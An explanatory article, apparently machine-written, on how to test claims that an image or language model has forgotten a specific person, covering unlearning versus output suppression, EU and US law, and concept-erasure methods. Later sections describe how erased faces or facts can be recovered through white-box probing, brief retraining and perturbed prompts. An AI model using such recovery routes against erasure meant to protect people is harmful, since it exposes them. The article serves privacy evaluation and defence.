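# How to verify that a generative AI model has forgotten a specific person

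## How a generative model comes to know a person, and what forgetting could mean

A generative model is a computer program that developers fit to a very large collection of existing material so that it can produce new text, images, sound or video. The collection nearly always includes material about people, such as photographs with names in the captions, news stories, biographies and forum posts. Some of those people turn up in what the model produces, and some of them want that to stop. Training a new model without their data would be the cleanest remedy, but for a large model it costs far too much to do on request, so researchers have developed cheaper procedures that alter a model after training. *Unlearning*, a term used mainly for language models, means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data or facts. *Concept erasure* means changing an image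 model so that it stops producing a chosen subject, such as one person's face. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "unlearning" to 2015. Privacy law motivated most of the early work, and researchers have since extended the word to cover copyrighted books, artistic styles and knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

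A developer who has run such a procedure may announce that the model has forgotten the *target person*, the individual whose likeness or personal facts the developer says are gone. This announcement is a *removal claim*, a written statement of what the developer has removed, from which system, and which attempts to recover it the removal is meant to withstand. Whether the claim is true depends on what the model originally held about the person and on what "forgotten" means.

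Odile Marchetti is a fictional retired stone carver. A thousand captioned photographs of her are online, 600 on her own website and 400 in newspaper galleries and relatives' albums. She has silicosis, a lung disease caused by breathing stone dust, and she once wrote about it on her blog. All of this went into the training data of an image model and a language model.

### How an image model gets from a name to a face

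Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models. During training, the program takes a real image, mixes random noise into it, and has a neural network predict which noise went in. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the mixing rule as

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise, and ᾱ_t shrinks towards zero as the step number t rises, typically to about 1,000. At the last step nothing of the image remains. The network also receives the caption. Its error is the squared difference between the true noise and its prediction, and training consists of adjusting the network's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its computation) so that this error falls.

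Generation runs the other way:

1. A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the prompt "a photo of Odile Marchetti in a café" into a list of vectors.
2. The program draws a field of pure random noise. A number called the seed fixes which noise it draws.
3. The network takes in the noisy picture, the step number and the prompt vectors, and predicts the noise. The program removes a little of it and repeats the step, many times over.
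4. What remains is the picture. In models on the plan of Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the design behind Stable Diffusion, the loop works on a compressed version of the image, and a decoder expands the result into pixels at the end.

Many systems run each step twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely.

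The seed matters a good deal when testing a removal claim. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) point out in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that the same prompt gives drastically different pictures with two different seeds. So one picture without Odile's face is only one of an enormous range of pictures the model could have produced.

In the classic design, words enter the picture through layers called cross-attention. Each location in the half-finished image supplies a query vector, and each token of the prompt (a word or fragment of a word) supplies a key vector and a value vector. With the queries stacked in a matrix Q, the keys in K and the values in V, the layer computes

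M = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. The entry in row i and column j of M is the weight that location i gives to token j, and each location then receives the corresponding weighted average of the values, MV. Hertz and colleagues plotted these maps for Google's Imagen model and found that the pixels of a bear drew on the word "bear". They also found that the early steps settle the layout of the picture.

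The name "Odile Marchetti" brings her face into the image through cross-attention, which makes those layers an obvious place to edit. But weights elsewhere in the network generate the face once the name has triggered it, and an edit that breaks the link between name and face can leave those weights unchanged.

Newer models have a different architecture. *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux as transformers that handle both text and image patches as sequences of vectors. Z-Image goes further and has no explicit cross-attention layer. According to *Z-Erase* (2026), applying older fine-tuning methods for erasure directly to such models makes image generation collapse. Successful erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.5 is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on a current model.

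### How a language model produces a fact

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In Aboulalaâ's account, the network compresses the preceding text into a single vector, takes the inner product of that vector with a vector for each token, and turns the results into probabilities with a softmax function. The program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. If a model completes "Odile Marchetti suffers from" with "silicosis", it does so because its weights, which number between a billion and a trillion, give "silicosis" a high probability in that context.

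A language model can write new sentences because similar contexts produce similar vectors, so an adjustment made for one context carries over to others. It does not look sentences up in a table. A table of every possible text would be too large to store, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens, and a table of only the training texts would give every new sentence a probability of zero. The training objective also does not distinguish true statements from likely ones. A correct answer about Odile may come from her blog or from a good guess based on stone carvers in general, and the text of the answer looks the same in both cases.

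### Why there is no record to delete

Odile's photographs and blog post are records in the training dataset, where a developer can find and delete them. Training on them makes many small adjustments to weights that every other example also adjusts. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) centre their argument in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* on the point that, unlike with a database, nobody can identify a particular set of parameters as the example and delete it. A developer can instead delete the records and then train a new model.

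How much a model retains also varies widely from person to person. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training images of a person an image model needs before it can produce a recognizable likeness. They generated 1,000 pictures of each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians (five prompts, 200 seeds per prompt) and used a face-recognition network to score the resemblance to the training photographs. They then sorted the people by number of training images and looked for the count at which the scores jumped.

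| Model | Celebrities | Politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 images | 234 images |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 images | 369 images |

The scores stayed close to zero for people with few images. Human raters largely agreed with the automatic scores (a rank correlation of 0.85). The figures come from 2022 models, and Verma and colleagues inferred them by comparing different people, because training a new model for each image count would have cost millions of dollars. The results therefore don't establish 364 images as a safe limit for a current system.

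The exceptions matter to anyone drawing up a list of data to remove. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images under that name, yet the model drew her fairly well. Another 12,177 images used the earlier spelling "Thandie", and the text encoder treated the two names as nearly identical. Cacee Cobb had 706 images, but the model drew her poorly, probably because only six showed her alone.

For most private individuals, then, an image model of that generation could never draw the face, and a claim to have removed it would be true but meaningless. Text may behave differently. Triantafillou and colleagues describe a standard measure of memorization, which is the probability that a model gets a training example right when the example was in the training data, minus the probability when it was not. Unusual examples score highest because nothing else in the data would have taught the model the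 answer. The original findings concern classifiers, though Triantafillou and colleagues say their argument also covers generative models. By that logic, a language model might memorize a private person's odd surname next to her telephone number, even if an image model cannot draw her face.

### Three meanings of forgetting

**The influence of the data is gone.** Here the edited model is compared with a *never-trained reference*, a model trained in the same way but without the target person's data. If the two behave alike, allowing for the random variation between any two training runs, her data no longer makes a difference. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this removal of influence. Triantafillou and colleagues call it "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept, including examples that nobody listed. A developer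 who reports that a model has "unlearned" Odile could therefore be using either definition.

The two usages also imply two references, a model trained without the 600 photographs from Odile's own website and a model trained without any picture or mention of her. They are the same only if the *forget set*, the list of data to remove, is complete, and Bogen and colleagues doubt that anyone can say what complete means. Should it include family photographs in which she stands beside her sister, or pictures where she is in the background?

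Suppose the developer retrains without the 600. The remaining 400 could be enough, on the 2022 figures, for the model to draw her if most of them show her alone. Similarly, Bogen and colleagues report that CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on Creative Commons images, can still produce a recognizable Mickey Mouse because the data included people's holiday snapshots from Disney World.

Suppose the developer removes everything about Odile Marchetti, including the blog, and trains a new language model that her data has not influenced. A user tells the model that she carved stone for forty years and has a chronic cough, and asks what is wrong with her. The model was trained on the records of other stone carvers, and it answers "silicosis". Bogen and colleagues describe the general case, in which a model retrained without one person's data can still reveal her health status by combining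 what it learned from similar people with what the user supplies.

**The knowledge is gone.** In this sense of forgetting, the model no longer contains the person's face or the facts about them, whichever document they came from. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish this "knowledge-level" removal from "data-level" removal and show how easily a test of one can be mistaken for a test of the other. They applied two unlearning methods to three language models, targeting a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and a set of texts on biological weapons. They then generated new passages that were related to the targeted texts but did not overlap with them. In 61.1% of cases, the usual metrics gave clearly different results for the two sets, mostly rating the related passages as less forgotten.

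A sensible claim of forgetting covers what the model holds about Odile in particular, not general medicine. Ensuring that no sensitive fact about her ever comes out would require the model to lose the connection between stone dust and silicosis, which nobody wants. A model can also lose its knowledge of her without matching the never-trained reference. After a destructive edit, every prompt containing "Marchetti" might yield visual static. Her face may be gone, but a model that had never seen her would have drawn a plausible stranger. Yoon and colleagues make a similar point about text. A retrained model may still give partly correct answers, so a model that refuses everything can score better on a forgetting test while being further from the reference.

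**The output is suppressed.** The target person no longer appears in response to ordinary requests, though the information may still be in the model. For example, a developer can train a language model to reply that it does not know who Odile Marchetti is, while everything from her blog may remain in its weights. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. The final stage of a language model, which turns internal activity into words, can become insensitive to a fact that the earlier layers still encode, and changing the final stage alone does not remove what those layers hold. In the experiments in *Suppression or Deletion* (2026), most of the approximate unlearning methods tested left the information recoverable from intermediate layers, even where the outputs suggested success.

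A filter around the model is also suppression. Bogen and colleagues note that the filter must be able to recognize Odile to block pictures of her, so the system as a whole has to keep some record of what she looks like. Other copies of her data may exist outside the weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists caches, the long-term memory of AI agents, and document stores that a chatbot searches before it answers. An unlearned model with a search index attached can still retrieve information about her from that index.

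Which meaning matters depends on the complaint. Suppression may be enough if Odile fears that a stranger will ask a chatbot for her diagnosis, provided it holds, but it does nothing for her if she objects that a company used her photographs without consent. The never-trained reference is the most exact of the three standards, but it is mostly impractical for large generative models. In *Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider it too expensive to build and insufficient even in principle, since facts can survive through paraphrase and association after the original passages are gone. They would judge success by whether the target still appears across a wide range of requests, which is easier to test but does not directly measure the data's influence.

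### What the tester is allowed to do

Whether suppression holds depends on the tester's access to the model. A tester with *black-box access* can only send requests and read outputs, as any customer can. A tester with *white-box access* can inspect and change the model's weights and internal activity. For example, they can take the activity halfway through a language model, feed it straight to the final stage, and see whether "silicosis" was the leading candidate before later layers lowered its rank. A tester who also has permission to retrain the weights can train the edited model briefly on new data and check whether information about Odile returns.

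The levels of access overlap a little in practice. An attacker may need the weights to search for a strange string of characters that makes the model answer, but can then pass the string to people who have only an account. Yoon and colleagues cite findings that changes to the weights made without hostile intent, such as small amounts of further training or storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, can also bring back content that had seemed forgotten. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware has all three levels of access.

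*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ties these levels to the meanings of forgetting. Suppression holds against black-box testers under standard conditions, while true forgetting, which the survey equates with matching a model trained from scratch without the data, should hold against everyone. However, a tester who retrains a model on fifty photographs of Odile Marchetti may well get it to generate her face, and the same retraining would work on a model never trained on her data. Success at that level counts against a removal claim only if the edited model can be made to generate her face more easily than the model trained without her data.

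## What the law requires, and how to write a claim that can be tested

If Odile Marchetti lives in the European Union, she can ask the developer to erase her data under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The right applies only on certain grounds, mainly that the developer no longer needs the data, that she has withdrawn the consent it relied on, that she objects and the developer has no overriding reason to continue, or that the developer used the data unlawfully.

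Article 17 also lets a company refuse to erase data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation, public health, legal claims, or archiving and research that erasure would seriously impair. A newspaper may therefore have good grounds to keep its gallery of her carvings online even if the developer has to erase her blog post about her lungs.

Under Article 5(2), the company must also be able to demonstrate that it complies. Odile doesn't have to find out whether the model knows her before she files a request.

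The company may not know either. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) describes a complaint from the Netherlands. The complainant had asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. OpenAI replied that it does not index its training data by person. It could search for a verified identifier, and it found no trace of the complainant's email address, but it acknowledged that such a search would miss other mentions. It promised to filter the verified data out of future training runs. The regulator heard nothing more from the complainant and closed the case. A search like this would miss Odile's photographs and blog post unless her email address appeared beside them, and a promise about future training would not change the current model.

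According to *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), the French privacy regulator CNIL expects companies to examine the model itself as well as its training data. But CNIL also accepts that a company usually cannot identify a particular person inside a model, and Grasshoff and colleagues worry that companies will use this as a loophole. CNIL says that a company may in principle refuse an erasure request because retraining costs so much. Juliussen and colleagues, quoted in the same survey, argue instead that people are entitled to full retraining because no other method has a theoretical guarantee.

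A company that has passed the data on must tell the recipients about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort (Article 19). This exception will often apply to AI models, because someone may download a model, train it further and publish the result, and companies seldom know who is more than one step away in this chain. Grasshoff and colleagues call these untracked descendants "models in the dark".

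### Whether the model itself holds personal data

Odile's rights extend to the trained model only if it contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when nobody designed the model to reveal that data.

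The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, and very unlikely that a query would reveal such data, on purpose or by accident. This must hold for each of those people, against all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Those means depend on cost, time, technology and who can access the model, so a public model may need stricter tests than one that only employees can use.

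The EDPB tells regulators to consider direct access to the model, so a developer cannot rely only on a filter around it. It also warns that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Developers should document the threats they considered, who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If a regulator cannot confirm from this documentation that the developer took effective measures, it can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, without showing that the model leaked anything.

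The EDPB's test applies to whole models, so a model that retained nothing about Odile would still fail if it could output someone else's address. But the same questions about access, effort and evidence apply to a claim about one person.

Five months earlier, one of Germany's regional regulators had reached the opposite conclusion about language models. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that they store no personal data at all. The argument runs as follows:

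1. The name "Mia Müller" becomes the tokens "M", "ia", " Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments refers to anyone. The weights capture only how fragments relate to one another.
2. The EU's Court of Justice has treated items such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. Tokens and weights have no such function.
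3. Researchers have extracted training data from models, but this takes expertise, and confirming the result requires access to the original data. It may also be illegal in Germany. The court counts only lawful means of identification that don't take disproportionate effort.

On this view, Odile could demand that a company correct or erase what its chatbot outputs about her, but she would have no rights over the weights. A company could also lawfully use a model that another company had trained unlawfully.

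The argument about fragments would also apply to ordinary computer files. A computer stores Odile's blog post as bytes that mean nothing individually, yet the file is still personal data. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection anticipates a version of this objection and replies that, unlike encryption, training has no key that restores the original data in full. That is true of the dataset as a whole, but Odile is worried about one fact, her diagnosis. If an ordinary question retrieves it, no expensive attack is needed, and it doesn't matter that the rest of the dataset can't be recovered.

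Hamburg is more convincing when it says that a plausible personal detail in an output doesn't prove memorization. The model may have guessed the detail, as it could guess that a stone carver has lung disease.

Not all German authorities have followed Hamburg. The federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) said that language models can reproduce personal information verbatim from their training data. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the models themselves as personal data. Even Hamburg accepts that people have rights over outputs, so a developer needs evidence about outputs under either view.

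### False statements and blocked names

In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. The case moved to Ireland, and noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed it as pending in late 2025.

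A second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway who asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. The crimes were invented, but the answer included his real home town and the correct number of sons. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model to be accurate about him. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026.

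The evidence in Holmen's case is thin on both sides. The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and pointed out that earlier prompts might have influenced the answer. noyb said that ChatGPT's memory feature was turned off. noyb accepts that ChatGPT stopped producing the story after OpenAI added web search, but a chatbot that retrieves web pages about Holmen could answer correctly even if its weights had not changed.

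Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million for inaccuracy, among other breaches (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and Xu and colleagues report that it won.

OpenAI has also blocked whole names. In December 2024, Willison (2024) listed six that made ChatGPT stop with an error: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. 404 Media reported that typing one of these names anywhere in a prompt triggered the error. The Berkman Klein Center (2024) at Harvard, which Zittrain directs, described the same failure when his name was the answer to a question. TechSpot found that even asking for a name backwards didn't get around the block.

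Some of these men had complained about false statements from ChatGPT, such as the claim that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery. He was in fact the whistleblower. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI responded by blocking his name. OpenAI soon unblocked "David Mayer", but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that the other names still failed.

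Willison noted that the block affected only the consumer apps. Programmers using OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API) saw no change. The claim "OpenAI's system no longer names Guido Scorza" would therefore have been true of the app and false of the API on the same day. A name filter also affects everyone who shares the name, such as the many people called David Mayer.

As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* directs people to a standard request called "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses". The request's name mentions only responses, so it does not commit OpenAI to removing the data from the model's weights.

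### Deletion and likeness laws in the United States

In the United States, deletion rights come mostly from state law. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents ask a business to delete personal information it collected from them. Since January 2025, the act has specified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which is closer to the EDPB's position than to Hamburg's. But the act excludes much publicly available information, so Odile's public blog might get no protection. Federal regulators have occasionally required companies to delete more than records. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' photographs.

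Laws on likeness and deepfakes mostly govern what people make and publish. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects a person's voice and likeness. It also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's likeness or voice without permission. A general image model would probably not qualify, but a small add-on trained to draw Odile might. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes. A developer could comply with all these laws even if its model could still draw her.

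### Ordering deletion, or ordering silence

Machine-learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering both a person's records and any model trained on them, although Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still open to debate. Destroying a model at one person's request would be extreme, because it was also trained on thousands of other people's data. Unlearning is a narrower remedy, but researchers now use the word both for removing the influence of a person's data and for suppressing outputs about them.

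Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression are different goals, and achieving one doesn't achieve the other. A deletion request under Article 17 may have nothing to do with outputs. Removal applies to identifiable items in the training data, while suppression usually targets something the model has put together from many sources.

In the Holmen case, deleting every document about him would not reliably have prevented the murder story, because the murders never happened and the model probably assembled the story from reports about other people. A filter could have blocked the story but left his home town and family details in the weights. noyb objects to leaving such data there, arguing that the GDPR applies to data a company processes internally as well as to data it shows to users.

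A regulator should decide which result it wants before it writes an order. If the developer had no right to use Odile's photographs, the order should require it to delete them and stop using models trained on them, or at least to retrain by a fixed date. The evidence would be a record of the deleted files and of the training run that excluded them. Bogen and colleagues suggest that developers could spread the cost by handling many people's requests in one periodic retraining run.

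If the harm comes from what users see, the order should specify the forbidden output and how often it may still appear, and the evidence would be test results. A rate of zero is unrealistic. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, and they want policymakers to think in terms of reasonable best efforts. If the person also wants their data deleted, the regulator needs a deletion log as well as test results, because a model can pass the tests even if the developer deleted no files, and may still produce the forbidden output after a deletion.

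### The parts of a removal claim

A removal claim should be specific enough that someone else could show it to be false. It needs at least these parts:

| Part | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Target | The person's names, former names and common misspellings, and whether the claim covers their face, voice or particular facts |
| System | The model version, and whether the claim covers its weights, adapters (small sets of extra weights), search index, saved user memories, filters and older checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) |
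| Tester | Whether the tester has black-box or white-box access, and what information about the person they may supply |
| Limit | How often the target may still appear, who or what judges this, and how much damage to other abilities is acceptable |
| Period | When the claim starts and ends, and which updates trigger a new test |
| Exceptions | Everything the person asked for that the developer could not change, could not test or had a legal reason to keep |

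A claim needs to include the different spellings of the person's name, as the two spellings of Thandiwe Newton's first name showed. It also needs to mention any filters, because a test with a filter on measures the filter and the model together. Older checkpoints matter because a developer may go back to one when an update fails, which would restore what the model had learned about the person.

Xu and colleagues turn the limits into a rule. Suppose V measures how much of the target remains, Q measures how well the system still does its job, and D measures unwanted changes to everything else. The developer passes only if

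V(p, a, h) ≤ ε_p, Q(h) ≥ η and D(h) ≤ κ

for every path p by which the information could come out, every type of access a, and every test date h. The developer must set the limits ε_p, η and κ before judging the results. With two paths (the image model and the chatbot's search index), two types of access and three dates, there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 measurements of V, and one bad result is enough to fail. An average could hide that result. If the developer skips one of the twelve, the claim is unsupported, even if the other eleven look excellent.

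Xu and colleagues also distinguish claims by how much of the system the evidence covers. A *model-level claim* covers the weights, adapters and behaviour of one model. A *system-level claim* also covers the search index, saved memories and other places from which the information could return. A *boundary-limited claim* identifies something within the request that the developer cannot change or check, such as a copy on another company's servers. A claim can be of more than one type. The developer cannot turn a failure into a pass by redefining the request to leave out the component that failed.

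### A weak claim and a testable one

Suppose that Odile asks the developer of a fictional AI system called Burin to remove her face and her diagnosis from every model it has released. The developer could reply:

> We have removed Odile Marchetti from our AI in accordance with the GDPR.

Almost nothing could prove this sentence wrong. If a programmer gets her portrait through the API, the developer can say it meant only the app. If the chatbot reveals her diagnosis, the developer can say it removed only the photographs. Merely blocking her name in the app would arguably make the sentence true.

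The developer could instead write:

> **Target.** This claim covers Odile Marchetti, the retired stone carver, including the spellings "Odile Marcheti" and "O. Marchetti". It covers her face and her silicosis, but not her voice.<br>
> **System.** The claim covers Burin 4 in the app and the API, including its weights, our adapters, our search index and saved user memories. We turned off all name filters for the tests.<br>
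> **Tester.** The claim applies to anyone who can send requests but cannot inspect or change the weights, and who supplies no picture of her and no hint about her trade or health.<br>
> **Limit.** Fewer than 1 in 1,000 images show a recognizable likeness of her, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers include her diagnosis. Accuracy on our fixed set of questions about other sculptors and lung disease falls by no more than two percentage points. We published the prompts and judging rules before testing.<br>
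> **Period.** The claim applies from 1 September 2026 to 31 August 2027. We will repeat the tests every three months and after every update, and will withdraw the claim if any test fails.<br>
> **Exceptions.** Burin 3, whose weights we published in 2025, can still draw her, and we cannot recall the copies. Burin 4's live web search may still quote newspaper articles about her.

This is a system-level claim about Burin 4, and it is boundary-limited because of Burin 3. Odile asked for removal from every released model, so the developer still has not fully met her request. By listing Burin 3 as an exception, the developer at least tells her where the problem is.

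The claim also doesn't cover someone with access to Burin 4's weights. It would help the developer answer an order about outputs, but it could not establish that the weights contain no personal data about Odile, because the EDPB expects regulators to consider direct access. It also would not prove that the developer deleted her photographs from the training data, which would take deletion records or perhaps a cryptographic proof. But she could challenge the claim with an ordinary account, the published prompts and enough attempts to measure a rate of 1 in 1,000.

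## How a person is removed from an image model

To make its claim about Odile true, the developer of Burin 4 has to change something between her name and the finished picture. It can alter the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the rest of the denoiser (the network that predicts the noise), or it can put a filter around the unchanged model. What may survive depends largely on which part changed. If the developer edits only the text encoder, for instance, the denoiser can still draw Odile, and an input that bypasses the encoder may produce her face.

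### Steering the picture away from a name

Many later methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It needs only the person's name and no photographs. The developer takes two copies of the model, freezes one and trains the other:

1. The trainable copy produces a half-finished picture from the prompt "Odile Marchetti".
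2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with her name as the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of her name.
3. The developer adjusts the trainable copy so that her name has the opposite effect.

In symbols, the trainable copy learns to predict

ε\*(x_t, t) − η · [ε\*(x_t, c, t) − ε\*(x_t, t)]

where ε\* is the frozen copy's prediction, x_t is the half-finished picture at step t, c is the name and η is the strength of the push. Suppose that at one point in the picture the frozen copy predicts 0.2 with an empty prompt and 0.5 with Odile's name. With η = 1, the new target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. A target of 0.2 would simply cancel the effect of her name. ESD goes further and pushes the picture away from her, which would not happen in a model that had never seen her.

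The result also depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, which depend directly on the words of the prompt. ESD-u trains only the other layers, which can add the features of a car to a picture even if the prompt doesn't contain the word "car". When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh, ESD-x removed his style from images whose prompts named him and barely affected other artists' styles, while ESD-u also removed traces of his style from theirs.

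By the same logic, ESD-x would block Odile's name, but a prompt that describes her without naming her might still produce her face. ESD-u should do more to stop the model from drawing her face, with a greater risk of damaging how it draws other people's. Attacks have since circumvented the erasure, although Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody could, even with access to the weights.

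### Giving the name a new meaning

Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn text vectors into keys and values. For each matrix, the developer looks for a new version W that minimizes

Σ ‖W c_i − W_old c\*_i‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

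The first sum runs over the names to erase. If c_i is the vector for "Odile Marchetti" and c\*_i is the vector for "a woman", this sum is small when her name produces the output that "a woman" used to produce. The second sum runs over the names to keep, and it is small when their outputs stay the same. Because both sums are quadratic in W, the best W has an exact formula:

W = (Σ W_old c\*_i c_iᵀ + Σ W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ c_i c_iᵀ + Σ c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

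Computing W takes less than a minute. But W is a compromise between all the names on both lists, and it gets worse as the first list grows. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists from Stable Diffusion and measured image quality with FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures (lower is better). The unedited model scored 14.49. The score rose only to 15.09 after 100 erasures, but it reached 72.40 after 500, and the pictures no longer matched their prompts well.

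UCE leaves every other weight in the denoiser unchanged, including those that helped to draw Odile. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a successor that repeats the calculation in a way that produces a sparse matrix, one with many zeros, but it edits the same cross-attention weights.

### Erasing 100 celebrities at once

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, combined a formula of this kind with training in order to erase many people together. Their method has three steps:

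1. **Clean the surrounding words.** The text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of Odile Marchetti in a café" the vector for "café" carries traces of Odile. Lu and colleagues demonstrated this with a puppy. They replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the marker at the end of the prompt, and the model still drew one. MACE therefore edits the key and value matrices so that the surrounding words behave as they would in "a photo of a woman in a café".
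2. **Train one adapter per person.** The model generates eight pictures of the person, and a segmentation program outlines the subject in each. Training then reduces the attention that the outlined area gives to the name. It concentrates on the later stages of generation, because the early stages form only a vague face that could be anyone's.
3. **Merge the adapters.** A second formula combines the 100 adapters into one set of weights. Simply averaging them makes them interfere with one another.

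For the test, Lu and colleagues chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew so well that an automatic detector recognized them more than 99% of the time. They erased 100 and tried to keep the rest. They also tested incomplete versions of the method:

| Version | Erased celebrities recognized | Retained celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48% | 93.88% |
| Step 1 only | 67.79% | 85.05% |
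| All steps, but with averaged adapters and no focus on the later stages | 0.08% | 32.16% |
| All steps, but with no focus on the later stages | 18.70% | 61.78% |
| Full method | 4.31% | 84.56% |

The version with averaged adapters erased the target celebrities almost perfectly, but it also lost about two thirds of the people it was supposed to keep. A developer who reported only how often the target celebrities appeared could present it as the best of the five.

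The 4.31% is an average over 100 people. It could mean that each person appears in about 4% of pictures, or that 96 no longer appear and four are almost unchanged, so none of them can learn much from it about their own case. It is also more than forty times the limit of 1 in 1,000 in the claim about Burin 4. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that overall performance declined as the number of erased celebrities rose from 10 to 100, and that this could be a problem for anyone who wants to erase thousands.

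The other methods did worse at this scale. With UCE, the model's ability to draw the retained celebrities declined quickly once the erasure list had more than 10 names. After either version of ESD, fewer of the pictures contained a face, whereas a reference model never trained on the erased people would still have drawn faces.

### How much of the network these methods touch

UCE and MACE both edit the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers and leave the rest of the denoiser unchanged. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li et al., 2026) reports that these matrices hold 2.23% of the denoiser's parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.27% in SDXL, a newer and larger model in the same family.

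The percentages show how much of the model the edit left untouched, and nothing about Odile has been removed from those layers. They don't measure how much of her face remains, because a change to 2% of the weights can ruin a model, and nobody knows how the information about one face is distributed across the layers. The untouched layers pass visual features from one part of the picture to another without receiving any text, and they were trained to do so on pictures that included hers. Deng and colleagues found that models edited in this way could still reconstruct erased objects from a partly finished picture, which gives the denoiser a starting point other than the text prompt.

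The paper's method, AVCE, therefore also edits the self-attention layers, which compare parts of the picture with one another. AVCE first uses the prompt to find where in the picture the erased subject is, and records the features there. It then shrinks the layers' response to those features, and finishes with a round of training on both kinds of attention.

Deng and colleagues tested whether erased objects remained inside the model, and AVCE did far better than older methods. But AVCE's training uses a signal based on this kind of test, so its good score is weaker evidence than a good score on an unrelated test would be. Deng and colleagues also note that their conclusions rest on one auditing procedure and three attacks.

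### Training against attack prompts

An image model can produce a person's face from text other than their name. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, added random noise to the text vector for "a photo of Church" and gave the result to an unedited model. With a moderate amount of noise, a classifier still had "church" among its top five guesses for 91% of the pictures. Many nearby vectors lead to the same subject, and an edit that targets only the name's own vector can miss the others.

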